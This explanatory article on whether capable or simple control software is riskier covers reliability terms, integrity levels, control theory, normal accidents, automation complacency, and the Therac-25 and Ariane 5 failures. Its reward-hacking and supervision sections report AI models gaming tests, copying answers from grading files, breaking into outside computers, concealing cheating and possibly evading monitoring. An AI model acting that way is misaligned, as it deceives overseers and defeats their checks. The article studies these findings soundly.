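# Capable or simple software in control systems: which is riskier, and how reliability engineering applies to AI

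## What are the parts of a control system, and what does reliability mean?

A control system is a loop in which sensors measure a process, a controller computes a response, and actuators such as valves, motors or brakes act on the process, which changes what the sensors measure next. Such loops run reactors, aircraft, trains, cars and medical machines, and in many of them the controller is now software. Some of this software does little more than compare a number with a limit, while some can plan, optimise or learn. An engineer replacing an old system may have to choose between a simple controller and a capable one. Whether the capable one is riskier depends on what "risky" means, and reliability engineering, the study of how and how often systems fail, has fairly exact terms for that.

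### The control loop

A reactor trip system is about as simple as a controller gets. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a training manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes one for a family of American pressurised-water reactors. It has four channels, each with its own temperature detector in the pipes that carry hot water out of the reactor. As the water heats up, the detector's electrical resistance changes, and a circuit converts that change into a voltage. A comparator checks the voltage against a fixed setpoint equivalent to 644°F (340°C). If the temperature is above the setpoint, a contact opens and the channel registers a trip. When at least two channels register a trip, breakers cut the power to the control rod drives, the rods drop into the core, and the reactor shuts down.

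An autopilot uses the same loop but has a harder decision to make. The type in most light aircraft controls pitch and roll, according to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It can hold a heading and an altitude, or fly a programmed course when the pilot connects it to the navigation system. Vertical navigation software adds a planning step. According to MITRE (2010), a US research organisation, the software computes a flight path that meets every speed and altitude restriction in the flight plan and stays within the aircraft's operating limits. It then sends guidance commands to the autopilot and the automatic throttle.

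The trip gives its one output once, and then an operator has to reset the channel by hand. The flight controller issues commands continuously, and each command changes the situation that the next must deal with. It has no equivalent of dropping the rods, because an aircraft in flight is safe only as long as something keeps controlling it. Rausand describes this kind of situation in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

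### Four kinds of controller

The trip is a rule-based system because its decisions follow fixed conditions that people wrote. Anyone with the drawings can read those conditions. The trip ranks lowest in capability, which here means the range and difficulty of the situations in which a system can perform its task.

An optimising controller, such as flight-path software, computes the action that best serves a goal within a set of limits. Its response to a particular situation may not appear in the code. A learned controller is usually a neural network. Training adjusts a large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit a body of examples or earn a high score, and the network then uses those weights to turn sensor readings into actions. No person wrote the conditions that determine its actions, and reading the weights does not directly reveal them.

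AI agents are the newest and most capable kind. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes agents that look up information, call other software, keep a memory, plan sequences of actions and change things in digital or physical environments. It models the agent as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting, which makes it the same type of system as the reactor trip. The agent's sensor readings are file contents and tool results, and its actuators are commands.

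The scale is rough. A small neural network that reads a dial is less capable than a good route optimiser, and many products combine different kinds of software. A self-driving car, for example, may use learned perception, an optimising planner and a few fixed rules for emergency braking.

### Capability and complexity

Complexity means how much someone would have to examine to know what a system will do: its states, its branches, and the interactions between its parts. It tends to rise with capability because a more capable system has to handle more situations. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, call the link almost unavoidable. It appears even in reactor trip systems. In some later plants of the type described above, engineers replaced several of the original trip circuits with a digital calculating module so that the system could compute more complicated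 limits.

Software can be more complex than its task requires. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of adding two columns of numbers in a feature-rich spreadsheet program. The user needs only the capability of a pocket calculator but takes on the complexity, and the lower reliability, of the whole package.

In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) distinguish problem complexity from programming complexity. Problem complexity is the complexity of the simplest version of an application that is still complete and accurate, while programming complexity is the complexity of what the programmers built. A program can be far more complex than its problem. In one business application they looked at, more than 80,000 functions in a middle layer could call three functions in the database, all to serve five functions at the top. They also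 argue that no design technique can make a program less complex than its problem, a principle they call conservation of complexity. Splitting a program into modules makes each part simpler but moves the difficulty into the interactions between them.

Wassyng and his co-authors use the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario as their main example. Its shutdown systems have about 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, and its control system has more than 500,000. The shutdown software compares readings with limits and, if one is crossed, starts a shutdown that nobody can reverse partway through. The control software has to keep a constantly changing chain reaction stable, within limits and at maximum power, and has to be able to undo its recent actions. They argue that the control software is harder to analyze by a much larger factor than the difference in size suggests, since the number of cases to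 check grows exponentially with size.

Conservation of complexity is a conjecture, as its proponents say, and nobody has a good measure of problem complexity. Lines of code are a crude measure even of programming complexity, and they don't work for neural networks, where a short program may run a very large set of weights. Still, Darlington's shutdown software is smaller mostly because it has an easier job, and it could not run the reactor. A fair comparison of simple and capable controllers has to hold the job constant or acknowledge that the simple system does less.

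### Fault, failure, reliability and safety

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines three widely used terms. A fault is a defect in the system. It can cause an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error reaches the outside, the system behaves wrongly in use, which is called a failure.

Suppose a programmer writes a software version of the temperature trip and types 664 instead of 644. The software now contains a fault, but it has no effect while the water stays below 644°F, which may be for years. Avižienis and his co-authors call such a fault dormant. When the temperature eventually reaches 650°F, that input activates the fault, and the rods stay up. If the mistake had been in the written specification and the programmer had copied it faithfully, the result would still count as a failure, because failure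 is judged by what the system is for, and a specification can itself be faulty.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. People often leave out the conditions, but Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A reliability figure therefore applies to a product in a particular environment. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and for which evidence exists, its operational envelope. Pan and colleagues apply this idea to AI, arguing that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an envelope and documented evidence, and that an average benchmark score provides none of these. For this reason, some researchers now measure the reliability of agents separately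 from their accuracy.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A system can be safe without being reliable, and vice versa. An automatic shutdown system that stops a reactor every week for no reason is unreliable, but it doesn't endanger the core. An autopilot that holds the selected altitude perfectly is reliable, but it will fly the aircraft into the next ridge if the pilot selected an altitude below the top of it.

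Hardware fails partly because it ages, as when valves corrode or relays stick, but software does not age. Littlewood and Strigini call it pure design, meaning that every software failure comes from a mistake in someone's thinking that a particular input exposed. A program that fails on an exact combination of input, internal state and timing will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Running extra copies does not help. Four temperature sensors are unlikely to break in the same hour, but four copies of the program with 664 in it will all miss the same event. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several components meant to back each other up.

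Even when software is deterministic, we describe its failures in terms of probability because nobody knows which faults remain or when an input will next trigger one. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Language models add another source of chance because they usually pick their words partly at random. An agent can therefore succeed at a task and then fail at the identical task a minute later.

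### Failure rates and integrity levels

Engineers measure reliability differently depending on how a system operates. For a controller that acts continuously, such as an autopilot, they use the failure rate per hour. If the rate is constant at λ, the probability of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, does not allow a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that wasn't built as a safety system. At that rate, the system has about a 92% chance of running for a year without failing.

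A reactor trip is idle nearly all the time, so its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the temperature passes the limit, is a more useful measure than an hourly failure rate. For comparison, HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divides both measures into four safety integrity levels. Rausand gives the bands for the two modes, and *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of workshop slides from an industry group called the 61508 Association, adds the matching risk reduction factors.

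| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The on-demand column applies to systems that face at most one demand a year. The two probability columns differ by a factor of about 10⁴ because a year has 8,760 hours, or nearly 10⁴. If a trip faces one demand a year and misses one in a thousand, it fails to stop an event about once in a thousand years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ times an hour.

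Reliability targets vary widely. The protection software of the Sizewell B reactor in England had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand. For airliners, regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type, and engineers usually translate this into 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total, so at that rate the chance of even one such failure is below one in ten.

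The 61508 Association works through a shutdown function with three pressure sensors, a duplicated computer and two valves, and calculates a failure probability of 1.29 × 10⁻³ per demand, which is level 2. The valves account for about four-fifths of that figure and the computer for less than 0.2%. The computer looks almost perfect because the formulas count only random hardware failures, which exclude errors such as a mistyped setpoint. For software, HSE explains, the standard instead lists development methods that suit each level. A program's level is therefore closer to a statement about how carefully people built it than to a measured failure rate.

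The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of the next edition closed on 13 November 2026. The changes include a clarification about artificial intelligence in the scope, according to IEC (2026), which publishes the standard. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date.

### Risk

Risk combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. Suppose a reactor's temperature passes the limit once in ten years, the trip fails on one demand in a thousand, and an accident would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.001 × $10 billion, or $1 million a year. A warehouse controller that jams every week, at $20,000 each time, loses about the same amount. Few people would find the two equally acceptable, so engineers usually consider probability and severity separately as well as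 multiplying them.

Whether a capable controller is riskier than a simple one depends at least on how often each fails and how much harm its failures do. Avižienis and colleagues include both in one of their definitions of a dependable system, which is one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Their older definition requires service "that can justifiably be trusted", so it also matters how well anyone can know the frequency and the harm in advance. With software, that is hard even in simple cases. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's good behaviour in one context is usually no assurance that it will behave well in a similar one. A more capable controller could fail less often than the system it replaces, yet leave its owners with weaker evidence of its failure rate when they first switch it on.

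## Why might a more capable controller be riskier?

There are five main arguments for expecting a more capable controller to fail more often or do more harm when it fails. They come from fields that mostly developed separately. Complex software has more room for faults. Tuning for performance can use up safety margins. Closely connected parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and a strong optimiser can exploit a badly written goal. Finally, people tend to give capable systems more authority and watch them less. There are serious objections to all five arguments, and some are strong enough to reverse the conclusion.

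### More complexity, more faults

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, put the link between complexity and faults into a formula in 2001. It rests on three postulates, which University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, lists: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the obvious ones, and every project has a finite budget. Sha's formula for the probability R that a program runs for a time t without failing is

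R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort that went into developing it, and k is a constant. This is the usual constant-failure-rate formula, with λ equal to kC/E. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of the paper, explains that complexity here means the number of steps needed to verify that the program is correct.

Only the ratio of complexity to effort matters, so a complex program can be more reliable than a simple one. If k and t are both 1, a simple program with a complexity of 1 and only 5 units of development effort has a failure rate of 0.2 and an 82% chance of getting through the period without failing. A program with a complexity of 10 and 200 units of effort has a failure rate of 0.05 and a 95% chance, because its developers spent 20 units of effort per unit of complexity instead of 5.

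The formula also implies that splitting a fixed budget among backup versions can make a system less reliable. Suppose a team has a budget of 10 for a program of complexity 1. If it writes one version, the reliability is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. If three groups each write a version on a third of the budget, each version has a reliability of only e^(−0.3), or 74.1%. A voter takes the majority answer, so the system works when at least two versions work. The probability of that is 3r² − 2r³, where r is the reliability of one version. This comes to 83.3%, so the chance of failure rises from 9.5% with one version to 16.7% with three.

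The three-version system does better than the single version once the single version is more than about 95.6% reliable, and safety software is usually supposed to be well above that level. With a budget of 100, for example, the single version fails 1% of the time and the three-version system only about 0.26%. Foo's summary concludes that the single version does better nearly all the time, but this holds only below the 95.6% level.

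The calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which is too optimistic. In one experiment, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. Still, *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that in the known experiments diverse versions were on average more reliable than a single one. Sha preferred to put the effort into a small, simple backup that handles only the critical functions, an arrangement known as the Simplex architecture.

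Sha chose the formula because it satisfies the postulates, and did not derive it from failure data. The postulate about complexity has some independent support. A 2013 MIT doctoral thesis by Sturtevant studied a real software project and, according to a blog summary by Teller, found up to three times as many defects per unit of code where the architecture was complex. But defects are faults, and many faults almost never cause a failure. It's also unclear what value of C to give a neural network, since verifying one could take more steps than anyone could carry out.

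### Optimal control and safety margins

A controller's designer works from a model of the process, and the model is always a little wrong. For example, valves wear, and aircraft get lighter as they burn fuel. The stability margin is how much of this error the control loop can tolerate before its corrections make deviations grow instead of shrink. The simplest kind, the gain margin, is for error in how strongly the process responds to a command.

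From the 1960s, control engineers could use a method called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control to compute the best controller for a linear process. The designer chooses a function that adds up squared deviations and squared control effort, then solves for the controller that gives it the lowest average value. This controller has two parts, a filter that estimates the state of the process from noisy measurements and a regulator that multiplies the estimates by fixed gains. If sensors measure every state directly, no filter is necessary, and the loop is guaranteed to stay stable even if the process responds half as strongly as the model predicts. In 1978 John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, showed by a counterexample that the full controller, with the filter included, has no guaranteed margin for such errors.

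The example is tiny. It has two states, x₁ and x₂, which change at the rates

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w and x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

where u is the command and w is a random disturbance. The sensor reads x₁ plus some noise. Without control, both states run away. The designer chooses q, the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and assumes a disturbance strength σ relative to the sensor noise. The optimal regulator gains then both equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gains both equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

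If the process responds m times as strongly as the model predicts, the loop becomes unstable whenever m is greater than 1 + 1/(fd). When q and σ are both near zero, f and d are both about 4, and a response 6.25% stronger than predicted is enough to make the loop unstable. When q and σ are both 100, the limit is about 0.7%. When they are both 10,000, it is about 0.01%, and no actuator behaves that predictably. Designers raise q to get tighter control, so in this example improving the performance the model predicts reduces the margin.

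A standard three-term (PID) controller is much simpler and does better here. It responds to the error, the error's accumulated total and its rate of change. It can keep the same process stable even if the process responds at only a third of the expected strength, and no increase in strength makes the process unstable. With one common tuning, however, it tolerates less delay than Doyle's controller with q and σ set to 1.

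The example is somewhat contrived, because the same disturbance affects both states at once. If the designer instead assumes a very strong disturbance that enters only through the actuator, the optimal design recovers nearly all the margin of the version with full measurement. Doyle suggested a similar approach in 1978, adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. The broader response was robust control, in which the engineer specifies how wrong the model could be, often frequency by frequency, and designs for the worst case in that range. This restores guarantees but sacrifices some performance, and the guarantees cover only the errors that the engineer thought to include.

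Bode's integral, which dates from the 1940s, sets a limit that no linear design can avoid. It concerns the sensitivity S, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at a given frequency ω. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that feedback halves the disturbance, and 2 means that it doubles it. Lecture slides by Chen, of the University of Washington, give the theorem for a stable loop whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies:

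∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0, over all frequencies from zero to infinity

At frequencies where feedback suppresses disturbances, the logarithm is negative, so it must be positive at other frequencies, where feedback amplifies them. Suppose a controller halves every disturbance across a band 10 radians per second wide. That contributes −10 × ln 2, or about −6.9, to the integral. If the amplification can spread evenly over another band of the same width, disturbances there double. If the sensors and actuators limit it to a band half as wide, disturbances there quadruple. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect. *Bode’s Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) quotes control researcher Gunter Stein's name for it, "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

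The integral is larger for processes that run away without control, where it equals π times the sum of their unstable growth rates. Doyle's process has two growth rates of 1, which add about 6.3 to the integral, and disturbances that would otherwise have doubled now grow by a factor of about 3.7. Stein (2003), in *Respect the unstable*, warned that inadequate control of such systems had already led to deaths.

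Bode's integral applies equally to a PID controller and an optimal one, so it is a reason to be careful about how much performance to demand of a loop, rather than a reason to prefer simple controllers. Robust design lets engineers choose the frequencies at which amplification occurs and limit its peak. For example, if S never exceeds 2, the loop gain can at least double before the loop becomes unstable. If an optimiser doesn't account for model error, nothing requires it to leave that margin.

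### Tight coupling and unforeseen interactions

Both of those arguments concern one program or one loop, whereas the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how the parts of a large system interact. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sorted systems by two properties. One is whether their parts interact in simple sequences or in complex ways that people cannot easily see. The other is how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine, however careful its operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because the design makes them unavoidable, even if they are rare.

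The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was Perrow's main example. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The reactor was losing coolant, yet the water level in the pressuriser looked high, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. None of these failures was unusual on its own. Perrow added that safety devices can make things worse, since each one is another part that can interact with the others.

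More capable controllers tend to connect more parts of a system, as when flight-path software links navigation, engines and autopilot. Ten components have 45 possible pairs, and a hundred have 4,950. Engineers have to work out which pairs matter, even though most never do.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this in AI coding agents. The agents wrote 30 programs, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. They could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that used the same features in combination, as a real user would. They passed nearly all the visible tests and did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores, measured at the 90th percentile (near the worst results), grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest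 gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues think this is because connections between features multiply faster than tests of single features. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, and some large programs split neatly into separate parts.

The main challenge to Perrow came from a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to run hazardous, tightly coupled technology with very few accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations trained constantly and treated small errors as warnings. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. On this view, accidents depend heavily on how people run a system,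 not only on Perrow's two properties.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the record of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the high-reliability view to do better, but found a series of near misses that fitted Perrow's view more closely. Neither theory gives a number an engineer could use. Perrow's "eventually" might mean ten years or ten thousand, and neither a long safe record nor a single accident is enough to show which theory is wrong.

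The Berkeley findings are only partly reassuring for software, because a program may pass a bad value through several others in milliseconds, while a carrier crew can notice something odd and stop a landing. Designers can instead loosen the coupling between parts of the system. The designers of American nuclear weapons prevented accidental detonation largely by isolating critical parts and relying on simple mechanical devices. Designers can protect a capable controller in the same way if they are willing to give up some of the connections that make it useful.

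### Exploiting a badly specified goal

An optimiser with the wrong goal is harder to predict than a reactor trip with the wrong setpoint. The trip goes wrong in one way, which anyone can see by reading the setpoint, but the optimiser's behaviour depends on how good it is at finding high-scoring actions. When a system scores well on the measure that people wrote down but does not do what they wanted, researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming.

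Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether the effects of a misspecified reward get worse with capability. They built four simulations, covering road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained neural networks on nine flawed versions of the intended reward, varying the networks' size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the intended reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular size.

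One of the sudden drops involved cars merging onto a motorway. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks merged the cars they controlled, which slowed the others a little. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway, but the stopped cars made no progress. The smaller networks' behaviour gave no sign that this would happen.

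The results were more mixed than the headline finding. In the Atari game, larger networks flew their plane more skilfully and also earned more of the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low, which some people would call good policy. Its true score fell because the true reward included a political penalty that the training reward had left out.

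Those networks were tiny by current standards. For the large language models behind today's agents, the link with capability is much less clear. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models coding tasks that could only be passed by cheating, and stronger models generally cheated more. SpecBench found the opposite trend, with smaller shortfalls on its hidden tests for models that score higher on a general knowledge test. The two define hacking differently. Being better at programming can't help a model pass ImpossibleBench honestly, whereas SpecBench counts any shortfall on the hidden tests as hacking, even when a weak model just can't get its features to work together. SpecBench did also catch some unmistakable cheating, including a "compiler" consisting of 2,900 lines of memorised test inputs.

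The type of training seems to matter more than general ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, here mostly on mathematics and coding. The eight settings included a sales job with an unreachable quota, where the model could log invalid sales. The rate of specification gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. Capability also played some part, because a few of the models had been too weak before this training to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

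*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar pattern in 13 models working with files and a command line. Two of them, both from DeepSeek, share the same underlying network. The one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of runs, against 0.6% for the other. The comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the two models differed in all of their later training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than either, exploited loopholes in 0% of runs, but it should have had one of the highest rates if capability alone drove reward hacking.

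There is some evidence of thresholds like those in the traffic simulation. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that hacking appeared only above a certain model size in one coding environment. When *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made three puzzle games progressively harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models hacked more often. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never hacked on standard tasks also did so more often on harder versions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a capable model because the job is hard.

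*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) infers no general effect of scale from these rates, because the tests differ in what they count and how much the model can see. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that one well-known result, in which models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, came from an artificial training sequence and occurred in under 1% of trials. Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), also calls the evidence on frequency mixed, but finds that more capable models use more sophisticated hacks. Early systems stumbled on quirks in a simulator, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into other organisations' computers, apparently to do well on a test.

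Reward hacking also makes capable systems harder to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. An engineer who needs a failure rate before installing a controller would face the same difficulty.

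The most practical response is to close loopholes in how the system's performance is measured. In one of Thaman's tasks, a model had to search a large log file for certain records, which took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file left over from the grading system that contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 did the task properly. Across the benchmark, such simple fixes cut the exploit rate by 87.7%, or 5.7 percentage points, without reducing the share of tasks completed. But someone has to find the loopholes first, and a more capable model may find ones that its developers missed.

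### Wider authority and less attention

A more capable controller usually has more authority, because the ability to handle many situations is useful only if the controller is allowed to act in them. A reactor trip system can only shut the reactor down, but a flight computer can command the engines as well as the control surfaces, and an AI agent with a command line can delete files as easily as it can read them. The worst possible failure is therefore more severe, even if failures are rarer.

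The usual safeguard is a human supervisor. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this works less well as automation improves. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part of the job. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, but manual skills fade without practice, and someone who has not been controlling a process knows less about its current state. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the supervisor may also be unable to check them in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may need the most spending on operator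 training.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how the reliability of an automatic system affects people's attention. Volunteers steered a marker, managed fuel and watched engine gauges on a flight-like computer task. An automatic system also monitored the gauges but sometimes missed a fault. Its reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with constant reliability were missing many more of the system's errors than the others were. When watching the gauges was the only job, nearly everyone caught the errors. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from combining steady automation with other work, as many control rooms and offices do.

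A less attentive supervisor doesn't necessarily make the whole system less safe. Suppose an old controller fails once in 1,000 hours and an alert operator catches 90% of the failures, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. If its replacement fails once in 20,000 hours and the operator, now bored, catches only 30%, one gets through about every 28,600 hours, and the system is safer. But if the replacement fails once in 5,000 hours, one gets through about every 7,100 hours, and the system is less safe. With these catch rates, the new controller has to be seven times as reliable as the old one for the system to be equally safe. Training can improve the operator's catch rate, and Parasuraman and others later found that briefly handing the task back to people made them better monitors afterwards.

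AI agents make supervision harder in two further ways. First, Zhao and colleagues observe that agents now write more code than developers can review, so in practice developers rely on automated tests, which a reward-hacking agent exploits. Second, supervisors often rely on the agent's own account of its work. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

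These reports somewhat reassured METR because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and OpenAI had disclosed it. METR added that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade monitoring, which a stuck relay cannot do.

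## How do simple rule-based systems fail?

A controller that follows fixed rules can kill people, even though it cannot game its goal or hide its errors from a supervisor. Five well-documented failures between 1979 and 2023 involved a radiation machine, a rocket, a missile warning network, an airliner and an air traffic computer. None of the software learned or planned, but some of it was large. The missile warning system had 84 computers and more than 10 million program instructions, according to *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The cases are therefore better evidence about rules that people wrote in advance than about small programs.

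### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times as large, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was a full-strength beam with no filter in its path. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

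Eleven Therac-25 machines went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official investigation took place. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electron. One part of the program had already started setting up the beam for X-rays, which took about eight seconds because several magnets had to move to new settings. This part was supposed to check for edits throughout, but a programming mistake switched the check off after the first of several short delays. The operator finished her correction within the eight seconds, so this part missed it and left the beam at X-ray strength.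 Another part read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, which had no filter. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on the relative timing of tasks that run at once.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the radiation had overwhelmed its detectors. Harmless stoppages were common, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the patient, who was getting up to find help, received a second burst. Later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the clinic put the machine back into service. Three weeks after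 the accident, the same sequence of keystrokes fatally injured another man. The hospital's physicist then practised with the operator until he could type fast enough to trigger the fault at will.

An unrelated fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a certain variable was zero. During setup, it added one to that variable on each of several hundred passes. The variable was a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the variable was zero, so the program skipped the check, and the patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

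AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors, yet it gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that the computer would select the wrong mode. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the failure, but it told customers that its modifications had made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. Staff at Yakima later cited that figure to explain why they had not blamed the machine for a patient's burns in 1985.

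The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault as the Therac-25 in Tyler. At a teaching centre in Chicago, new students kept blowing its fuses and tripping its breakers, sometimes three times a week, because they edited their entries in unusual ways. No one was hurt, because the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. AECL's eventual changes to the Therac-25 included an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a circuit that shuts off the beam after one excessive pulse.

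### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a navigation unit reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function in its software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it, presumably because changing software that worked seemed unwise.

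The alignment function converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as quickly as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. A backup unit with identical hardware and software had shut down for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces then tore the rocket apart.

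Engineers had found seven variables that might cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that physical limits or large margins would keep those values in range. That was correct for Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against that trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the real units. According to the Board, feeding simulated flight data to a real unit on the ground would have exposed the fault.

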